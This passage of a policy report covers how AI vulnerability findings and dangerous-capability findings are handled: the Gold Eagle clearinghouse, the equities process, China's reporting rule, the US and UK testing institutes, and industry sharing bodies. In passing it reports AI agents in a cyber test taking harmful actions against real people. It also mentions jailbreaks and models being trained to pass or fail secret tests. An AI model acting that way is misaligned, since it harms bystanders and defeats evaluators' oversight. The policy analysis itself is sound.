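Findings about the models themselves fall under a separate section of the order, which sets up voluntary government testing before release. Under that section, the NSA's director decides which models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". In practice, information about models overlaps with information about software flaws. If one company's unreleased model suddenly found hundreds of serious flaws, anyone who handled the reports could infer what the model can do.

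### From a batch of reports to a patch

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to examine an open-source library in its payment software, and the model lists 300 possible flaws. Before the scan, Gold Eagle could tell the bank whether another participant had already examined the library, a step the order calls deconflicting. After the scan, it would remove duplicates, check which flaws are real and rank them. According to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure then open cases in VINCE. The CERT Coordination Center can then contact the library's maintainers and other affected vendors.

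Lawyers who advise companies on the system disagree about the order of these steps. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes the same route as CISA, but the law firm Steptoe says reports go to VINCE first and then to Gold Eagle. CISA is more likely to be right, since it runs the disclosure programme. Still, the government has not said clearly enough which officials will read a finder's report first.

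A team of industry and government engineers is meant to help fix the flaws. At the launch, officials were still building a way to share details of the flaws without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold Eagle cannot make a company fix anything, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a coordination mechanism.

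Officials said in July that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws, but they have not said publicly how many it has confirmed or helped to fix. CISA published a fact sheet on August 14, and by September 9 federal transit officials were referring bus and rail operators to the system, according to APTA Passenger Transport's *Critical Cybersecurity Updates for Transportation Stakeholders* (2026).

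Its leadership has since changed. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who presented Gold Eagle to the press, left in November. Matishak (2026) reports in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, is acting in his place and that the nominee to lead CISA may not win Senate approval.

### Doubts about capacity and overlap

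Katie Moussouris, who had defended Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 jailbreak, thinks a clearinghouse could be valuable if it checked reports before they reached overworked volunteers. But in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* she argues that finding flaws was never the bottleneck. Faster reporting does little to help maintainers who have no time to write patches. Anthropic's disclosure programme had reported nearly 1,600 valid flaws, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, about 6%.

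Staffing could cause a second delay. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center does not have funding for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. The Software Engineering Institute replied that automation and AI would analyse and rank reports before they reached the centre. Staff would then have less sorting to do, but they would still have to negotiate with vendors.

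Coordinated scanning can help only its participants. Researchers outside the program will scan whatever they like and report directly to the maintainers. Moussouris therefore expects a smaller benefit, that government agencies will stop examining the same code as each other.

By the time Gold Eagle arrived, IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard had all launched coordination projects within a few months. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government had no need to step in and should rebuild CISA, which has lost staff and partnerships. CISA says Gold Eagle supplements private efforts and does not replace them. Stamos and Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, both work for companies in this market, but Lorenc sees an important role for the government in telling people about a flaw and what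 to do about it. A small water utility, for example, may have no other source of that advice.

Treasury's leadership of Gold Eagle drew more consistent criticism. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which helps explain the choice. But Moussouris says Treasury has no experience coordinating disclosure and lacks the trust that researchers have placed in the CERT Coordination Center over decades.

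### A store of unpatched flaws

A single database of unpatched flaws in important software would be an obvious target for hackers. In late November, an intruder got into some of the systems of the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. The FBI and CIA had also suffered recent breaches, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026). None of these incidents is known to have involved Gold Eagle, but they make it hard to argue that a department can hold such material safely just because it is part of the government.

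Companies also worry about what officials might do with a report. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by submitting flaws. The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which can shield companies from liability and exempt what they share from freedom of information requests. A senior official said Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act, which was due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed it. K&L Gates says companies should not assume the Act covers reports sent through a university's platform.

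Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that companies may hesitate most to report flaws that have no fix yet. These reports are the ones defenders most need early, and also the most useful to an attacker.

### Why the recipient may want to keep the flaw

The NSA protects American government systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it has reasons both to disclose a flaw in a widely used router and to keep it secret.

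The order gives the NSA a consulting role in the clearinghouse, and its parent, the Defense Department, supports the operation. The department also sponsors the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre. K&L Gates points out that such centres must be objective and free of conflicts of interest, which is a reason to trust them with sensitive data, but must also fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor. No public evidence shows that the NSA has exploited a flaw reported to Gold Eagle, but the published rules do not bar its hackers from seeing reported flaws.

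An agency that wanted to exploit a flaw could delay its disclosure without blocking it, by giving the flaw a low priority. In a system with too few analysts and thousands of reports, outsiders could not tell whether a report had waited six weeks because of a backlog or because somebody was exploiting the flaw.

Reporting a flaw to the manufacturer as well as the government largely avoids this problem, because the manufacturer can start work on a patch immediately. But the order also directs the clearinghouse to discover flaws itself. When officials find a flaw by running a model, there may be no outside researcher who knows about it and can complain if it stays secret.

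### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw it holds or keep it for intelligence, policing or military use. Under the charter of this Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the White House published in November 2017, a decision goes through four stages:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, unknown to the public, submits it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends disclosure or secrecy.
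2. Other agencies with an interest in the flaw say whether they agree.
3. If they cannot settle a disagreement, a board of agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government aims to inform the vendor within seven business days. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders the decision every year.

The board considers how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, whether others are likely to find the flaw and how valuable it is for spying. Its members include Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security as well as the Defense Department and the CIA. Defensive interests are therefore represented in its votes, but the NSA runs the secretariat and has a stake in many of the decisions.

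The charter has large gaps. An agency that buys a hacking tool under a non-disclosure agreement may be unable to reveal the flaw the tool exploits. The charter also appears to exempt flaws reported by outside researchers if an agency intends to disclose them quickly. This exemption would spare most reports to Gold Eagle a slow review, but officials would decide which reports are meant for quick disclosure. Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the White House's launch announcement mentions the equities process, so it is unclear whether flaws that Gold Eagle discovers itself must go through it.

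Outsiders can check little of the process's work. The first public figures, which Senator Ron Wyden released and the journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025, show that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including 10 that it had first reviewed in earlier years. The government did not say how many it kept secret, so outsiders cannot calculate what share it discloses.

In the best-known case of secrecy, the NSA reportedly used a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. It warned Microsoft only after learning that someone might have stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. In May, the WannaCry attackers used it to disrupt British hospitals and many other organisations that had not updated their computers. The case predates the 2017 charter, though an earlier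 version of the process already existed.

Supporters of secrecy can reply that some flaws give the government access it could not otherwise get to the systems of terrorists or hostile states. That argument is weaker if someone else is likely to find the same flaw soon. In 2017, Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND estimated the chance that others would find a given flaw within a year at about 5.7%, while Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated it at 15% to 20%.

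Both estimates describe a time when people did most of the searching. Chainguard rediscovered the PHP flaw in a few hours from a vague hint, which suggests that the chance of rediscovery is now considerably higher for at least some software. This strengthens the case for disclosure, because keeping a flaw secret protects nobody if others will soon find it. But it also gives an agency a reason to exploit a flaw quickly, while it still works.

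### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 1, 2021, China has required companies that supply network products there to report a flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. The rules also prohibit people from giving undisclosed details of a flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. Researchers generally may not publish details before a patch is available unless the authorities agree.

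The government soon showed that it expected early notice of flaws. In late 2021 a researcher at Alibaba's cloud company followed coordinated disclosure practice by telling the Apache Software Foundation about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software that runs on servers around the world. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it.

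*Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, provides the most detailed evidence on where the reports go. It traces the ministry's reports to China's national computer emergency team, which shares flaws with partners including an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The reports can therefore reach people who hack foreign systems, but the study does not show that those people used any particular report.

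Other evidence is consistent with the suspicion but doesn't prove it. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule might help explain why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. Before the rule existed, the security company Recorded Future had found that a database run by the Ministry of State Security published most flaws quickly but was slow to publish dangerous ones that hackers were exploiting. After the company reported this, the database's operators changed the original publication dates of at least 267 entries, which made the delays harder to see. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for the change.

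| | Flaw reported to Gold Eagle | Flaw discovered by a US agency | Flaw covered by China's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | None | The agency submits it to the equities process, with exceptions | The supplier must tell the ministry within 48 hours |
| Direct warning to the vendor | The finder may give one | Depends on the government's decision | The finder may give one |
| Warning to other foreign defenders | The finder may give one, subject to any contract | Depends on the government's decision | Prohibited before disclosure |
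| What outsiders can check | Whether and when an advisory appears | In 2023, the number of flaws disclosed | Very little |

The American system is much better than the Chinese one for finders, who can refuse to take part, warn others and publish. These freedoms also limit what officials can do with a report, but only when somebody outside the government knows about the flaw. A flaw found by an official running Mythos could reach an intelligence agency before it reached the vendor, much as a report to the Chinese ministry could.

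### What a finder could verify

A finder's best safeguard is to tell the vendor before the clearinghouse, or at the same time. The finder then does not have to trust the government's promises, and can still publish if nothing happens.

For reports that go only to the clearinghouse, a dated receipt would make delays visible. The finder could run the report through a hash function, which turns a file into a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The clearinghouse would sign the code and the time of receipt, and the vendor would record when it received the same file. The two records would prove how long the government had the report before the vendor did, without revealing anything about the flaw. If the clearinghouse also published the typical and longest delays, finders could see whether certain products always took longer. Moussouris wants Gold Eagle to measure repair times from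 the start because otherwise nobody will know whether it helped.

Flaws that the government discovers itself need a different check, because no outside finder holds a receipt. The clearinghouse could record every flaw when it first appears in a model's output, log everyone who opens the file, and keep the file from staff who conduct attacks until the vendor knows about the flaw. An auditor would then compare the log with the disclosures. Treasury's inspector general already audits how the department handles shared cyber information, as in *Audit of the Department of the Treasury's Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026). But inspectors general belong to the executive branch, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. An auditor who reported to Congress, or one chosen jointly by the government and the participating companies, would be harder to remove.

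Logs cannot rule out that an official who read a report described it to a colleague. Finders could verify that the vendor received the report promptly and that a patch followed, but not that nobody exploited the flaw in the meantime. A short delay limits the damage, because a patch eventually makes knowledge of the flaw much less useful.

A dangerous capability finding has no such limit. An intelligence officer who learned how to bring out a model's ability to attack banks could use the method months later, as long as the model remained available. A finder who feared this could tell the government that the model had crossed a threshold and how serious the danger was, but give the method only to the developer and an independent tester.

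## Government testing institutes in the United States and Britain

A finder can keep a method from a government only if the government has not already discovered it. The United States and Britain each have an institute that looks for dangerous capabilities by testing models before release. The US institute began in 2023 as the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Britain founded its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also in 2023. Both institutes rely on companies to hand over their models voluntarily.

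### How the institutes get models

CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, it added Google, Microsoft, and xAI, but not Meta. It also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan.

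The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent agency, describes the terms in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can test models before and after release, do research with the developers and work in classified facilities. Developers often give the centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements, and some of the models were still unreleased.

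A company can withdraw from its agreement at any time. The Next Web points out that no statute requires the testing and that CAISI cannot delay a release, whatever it finds. The government had to use export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June.

UK AISI also relies on voluntary access, which has sometimes been extensive. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and internal security information. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, their findings led the company to change its defences. Testers need access before launch to influence the safeguards a model is released with.

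The British institute has a much larger budget. An Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. The Next Web gives the American centre just under 200 staff, but the true number is probably lower, since $10 million would come to about $50,000 per person before any spending on computers.

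### Who learns the results

The testers usually tell the developer about their findings directly, since one purpose of the US agreements is to encourage companies to improve their products. Other US agencies also learn a great deal, because CAISI runs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the government, and evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests. An intelligence official could therefore see a finding before CAISI had decided whom to tell.

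NIST does not mention sharing results with foreign institutes in its description of the agreements. The UK's AI Security Institute has looked for partners abroad, and lists a closer partnership with its Australian counterpart and a joint statement with Germany, both from 2026.

The two institutes now differ most in what they tell the public. In April the AI Security Institute published its cyber evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only selected organisations could use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Readers learned that Mythos could complete the attack and roughly how reliably, but not how to repeat the result.

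CAISI also published evaluations until mid-2026, though it had no obligation to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing.

### The halt to publication

A week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the account relies on unnamed sources and identifies Sean Cairncross, then national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI would continue to test models and share results within the government. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's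 AI agenda.

The evidence that the centre stopped publishing its research is stronger than the evidence that it was instructed to stop. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press stated without qualification that the centre no longer published its research.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report can point attackers to a model. But a complete halt also withholds reassuring results, and the timing was poor. The *Journal*'s article appeared on the day Anthropic launched Fable 5, three days before the Commerce Department's letter. If the article was right, CAISI could not publish its opinion of Fable 5's safeguards during the dispute over them, which may explain why Anthropic and a US official could give such different accounts of it.

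### The unpublished framework for covered frontier models

Executive Order 14409 also moved decisions away from CAISI. It gives the main responsibility for pre-release testing to the Treasury, the Defense Department through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through the cyber agency CISA. The commerce secretary has only a consulting role, through NIST's director, and the order does not mention CAISI.

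Under the order, the NSA's director uses classified cyber tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model is covered without learning why. The order sets no such threshold for biological or chemical abilities.

The order called for a voluntary framework for how companies would give the government early access to covered models. An unnamed White House official said on August 3 that the framework was complete, but the administration would not release it. The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official replied that the government does not have to broadcast everything that is unclassified.

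Officials went through the document with companies the next day. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present. What outsiders know of the contents comes from people briefed on the meetings, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) does not name. By their account, the framework:

- covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, without clearly defining either condition;
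- excludes open models;
- requires the government to store models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who uses them;
- divides the review among several offices.

The access logs would provide real protection. Excluding open models is harder to defend, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This lets testers examine nearly the same system that customers will use, but leaves the developer little time to change it.

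Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules. Keeping the tests secret makes obvious sense, since developers could otherwise train a model to do well or badly on them. The case for keeping the rest of the framework secret is much weaker. The framework is supposed to contain the nondisclosure rules for government testers, which would determine whether an official who learns of a dangerous capability may warn a hospital or a foreign agency. It should also identify the "trusted partners" who receive models early, but most of the industry did not know who they were, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The White House had still not released the document as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI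 models remains hidden* (2026).

### The dispute over who tests first

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations on September 1 without first giving it to UK AISI. The *Financial Times* reported that this was the first major model a company had kept from the institute before launch, and that comparable US organisations did get access. Anthropic did not explain the decision.

On September 24 Politico reported a likely explanation, which was that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior administration official said the policy applied to every new frontier model and was meant to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official justified it "because they're American companies." *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute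 tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day and that both companies declined to comment. No document is public, but unnamed American and British officials have supported the story, so the evidence for it is stronger than for the report about the June instruction.

The request put US testing first but did not ban British testing. UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month, which Britain's Cabinet Office cited as evidence that cooperation continued. But if UK AISI had to go second, it might not get to test at all. If the US review took the full 30 days, and UK AISI then needed a few days for automated tests and two weeks for manual work, the developer would wait almost seven weeks. The two institutes could do the same work in 30 days if they tested at the same time. A company racing its competitors would be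 tempted to launch as soon as the US review ended.

The Trump administration then reversed the request, the *Telegraph* reported on October 11. The administration and both companies did not immediately reply to Reuters' requests for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI apparently lost and regained its place in about six weeks, and neither government had published a decision.

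### Reports of White House control

CAISI had three leaders between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was director for four days before the White House forced him out, reportedly because of his connection to the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

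In October The Information, a technology news site, reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. A White House official told the site that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a senior Commerce official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the centre. If they accepted then, the White House was already helping to run CAISI when the government acted against Fable 5.

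In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report to it informally. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions, but said that Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

The anonymous sources include a White House official who defended the new arrangement, so some transfer of control probably happened. Its effect is less clear. Critics worry that officials could soften findings to please the technology industry, though they do not allege that anyone has altered a result. While CAISSI publishes nothing, outsiders would have little chance of noticing if someone did. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

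### Applying the four tests of independence

| | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Who funds it? | The US government, with about $10 million a year | The British government, with roughly $80 million a year |
| Who appoints and dismisses its leaders? | The administration | The British government |
| Who can obtain what it holds? | The officials it answers to, and agencies that join its tests | The ministers it answers to |
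| Who can withdraw its access? | Each developer | Each developer and, in practice, the US government |

Neither institute is a neutral intermediary, because a president or minister can usually just ask a government institute for its results. For a private body, the main threat to the confidentiality of its files is a court order.

Public money gives both institutes some independence from developers, and UK AISI has enough of it to build its own tests and attract specialists. CAISI is in a weaker position because it is small and relies on companies for both access to models and political support, which gives it good reason to avoid antagonizing them. It is the industry's main point of contact in the US government, and OpenAI has publicly urged policymakers to strengthen it.

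Burns's successors could reasonably conclude from his removal that their jobs depended on the White House's view of particular companies. He had just left Anthropic, and the administration was fighting the company at the time. His removal could also count as protection against capture, since he would have had to test Anthropic's models, but he had already given up valuable stock in the company.

UK AISI's main weakness is access to models. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, considers it more capable overall than its American counterpart. Despite its money and staff, it could not test Mythos 5.1 before release because the developer, based in another country, decided not to share the model, apparently at that country's request.

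### The case for government testers

Government testers can check a finding against intelligence reports, which is also the main attraction of Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center. This matters because a model that helps with only one difficult step in making a pathogen is much more dangerous if some group has already completed every other step. Government testers can also run nuclear and biological tests that might be illegal for a private evaluator.

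Secure facilities also make companies more willing to hand over models that lack safeguards. An independent body would need similar storage, access controls and staff checks, and would probably take years to build them.

State ownership does not guarantee safety, however. Federal files on models could attract hackers, as the Congressional Research Service warns, and so could Gold Eagle's store of flaws. Testing also carries risks. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how AI agents in one of its cyber tests took harmful actions against real people on the open internet.

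Another drawback of classified testing is that outsiders cannot repeat it. If the NSA told a developer that its model had crossed a secret threshold on a secret test, the developer would have to decide whether to trust the result without being able to check it. The two sides in the Fable 5 dispute already had that problem with unclassified evidence.

### Why other states may need a different holder

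The US official's explanation for the September request shows the difficulty. A government has good reason to protect its own systems before a dangerous model spreads. But if the developer releases the model as soon as the US has prepared, defenders in other countries face the same attackers with no warning.

The US government also wants to use these capabilities. Three days after Executive Order 14409, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA, which judges how dangerous a model's cyber abilities are, also has its own uses for them. The Next Web reported in May that the agency was already using Mythos.

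The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. By then, selected US organisations had Mythos 5.1. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects allies to keep facing such delays because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called it "unserious" to build British AI strategy on UK AISI beyond the next two years. The October reversal counts against such a firm forecast, but it also showed how quickly American policy can change.

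Some countries would find Britain a more acceptable recipient than the United States, since it publishes more and has fewer leading AI companies to protect. But UK AISI also answers to a national government, which might want its own hospitals to prepare first.

Other states could begin preparing if they knew only the first two layers of a finding, the threshold and its seriousness. UK AISI's publication on Mythos shows that a government can share this much about a restricted model, so the need to keep the method secret is a poor reason to tell other governments nothing.

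### What a statute could change

A statute could end the institutes' dependence on developers' goodwill. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said after the Mythos 5.1 episode that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth". In the United States, several draft bills would make the testing centre permanent, require companies to submit models and let it set conditions on their release. A clear law would also have more force than announcements. In October the White House's AI task force said companies must report security incidents involving their models, but its statement specified no penalties for failing to do so (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

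Congress could also fund the centre for several years at a time and give its director a fixed term. To prevent another silent halt, it could require that when a model crosses a threshold, the director tell the developer, the responsible agencies and named partner institutes within, say, 14 days. An official who wanted to delay the notice would have to give a congressional committee written reasons. The law could cover biological as well as cyber abilities, and could apply to open models before their release.

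These rules would not make the centre independent of the state. A later Congress could cut its budget, and a president might dismiss its director despite the fixed term, much as Trump dismissed inspectors general whose offices Congress had created. The centre would also need intelligence from agencies that could decide what to show it.

Parliament could require testing before a company sells a model in Britain, but the company could launch elsewhere first or stay out of the British market. If the US government imposed export controls on the model, as it did with Fable 5, an American company could violate them by obeying the British law.

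## Bodies created or paid by the AI companies

No US law requires developers to submit their models to outside tests before release, so the companies have largely arranged their own scrutiny. They exchange some findings through an industry association. Three of them plan to create a standards authority, and six have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Each arrangement depends on the companies for money, access or both.

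### The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the forum announced that all six companies had signed an agreement to share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to tamper with a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

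The other members receive the information. This works well for a jailbreak, because a technique that defeats one company's safeguards often defeats another's, and each developer can block it. It is less useful for a dangerous capability. If Google learned that an Anthropic model could help a novice grow a virus, it could test its own models for the same ability, but it could not tighten screening at a company that makes DNA to order, so somebody would still have to warn that company.

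The agreement also left out xAI and every Chinese developer. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot had a model that almost equalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The forum has disclosed little about how its members use the agreement. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to exchange signs that Chinese competitors were copying their models by training on the outputs. That use protects the members' own products. The forum has not published a count of capability findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether any member has shared one. Amazon and Anthropic both belonged to the forum when Amazon found the Fable 5 jailbreak, but nothing public suggests the forum helped them judge how serious it was.

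### Sharing centres in other industries

Companies in many sectors exchange reports of attacks through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC. In 1998 the US government encouraged industries to set up ISACs, and banks formed one of the earliest the following year. A bank that spots a new fraud email can report it to the banks' ISAC without revealing its name to the other members. Staff check the report, label it to show how widely members may share it, and send it out so that other banks can block the sender.

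Banks have a good reason to take part in their centre, because the same criminals attack all of them and their reports describe crimes committed by others. An AI company that reports a dangerous capability is describing its own product and showing its rivals what its next model can do. The banks' centre also warns the companies that need to defend themselves, whereas the Frontier Model Forum warns other developers.

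The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC) to bring in more defenders. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, with help from CAISI and the national cyber director, and it would share information about AI security threats with operators of critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether the centre has opened. Gold Eagle now does some related work, but only on software flaws.

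Relying on government support would also make such a centre less secure financially. The ISAC for US state and local governments lost its federal funding in September 2025 and began charging its members.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a body that both sets rules and passes on information. OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026, that the three were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would proceed without government oversight. They hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. No launch had been reported by early December.

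The original idea gave the government a larger role. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a federally overseen body on July 14. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan inside the administration, under which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would have supervised the body. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support in the White House (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed new AI rules, and officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

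What is known of the authority's design comes from unnamed people close to the talks. A Chinese summary of their account, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, describes four functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before release;
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- turning the companies' existing voluntary promises into specific practices;
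- setting qualifications for independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work. None of the reported functions includes receiving a finding from an outside researcher or warning a hospital. The incident rules might eventually lead to such warnings, depending on who receives the reports.

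The group discussed several people for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about the top job, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm a16z, advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026.

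Two possible scientific advisers know the subject unusually well but have ties that the authority would need to manage. Beth Barnes runs METR, an evaluator that needs developers' permission to test their models. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The working group had not contacted everyone on its list.

The companies have not published the authority's funding terms. Hassabis expected most of the money for his version to come from industry.

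### What FINRA has that the plan lacks

The three companies modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. FINRA also licenses individual brokers and monitors trading for manipulation. The SEC oversees it. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that members' fees fund FINRA.

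Federal law gives FINRA its authority over unwilling companies. A broker that resigns from FINRA generally loses the right to deal with the public. The law also limits FINRA's power. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling a brokerage until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join? | Almost every firm that trades securities for the public | Nobody |
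| Who approves its rules? | The SEC, in most cases | No government body |
| Who hears appeals? | The SEC, then the courts | Not disclosed |
| Who can remove its leaders? | Its board, or the SEC for cause | Not disclosed |
| Who has most seats on the board? | Governors from outside the industry | Not disclosed |

An AI company that disliked one of the new authority's findings could leave. The authority would have no power to demand a model or a document, and no outside regulator could overrule it if it was too lenient with a founding company.

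Critics call FINRA too gentle despite federal oversight. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none, although a consulting firm that advises on securities lawsuits counted at least 13 that deserved the label.

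FINRA's board does not fully solve the problem either. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, who include the NSA's former chief AI officer and NIST's former chief AI adviser, analyze the AI proposals for the Council on Foreign Relations in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They note that public governors outnumber industry ones on FINRA's board, but that conflicts of interest among the public governors can gradually change its priorities. An AI authority could easily require a public majority, but it would also need rules on who counts as independent and where members may work afterwards.

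### Hassabis, Amodei and the power to block a release

The main arguments for an industry-funded body are speed and skill. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests revising the tests perhaps every three months, because models soon outgrow them. The body would need enough money to hire leading researchers and pay for large amounts of computing power. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

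Up to 30 days before release, companies would voluntarily submit models that passed certain benchmarks for testing. Once the tests proved reliable, the US could require models to pass them before deployment there. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

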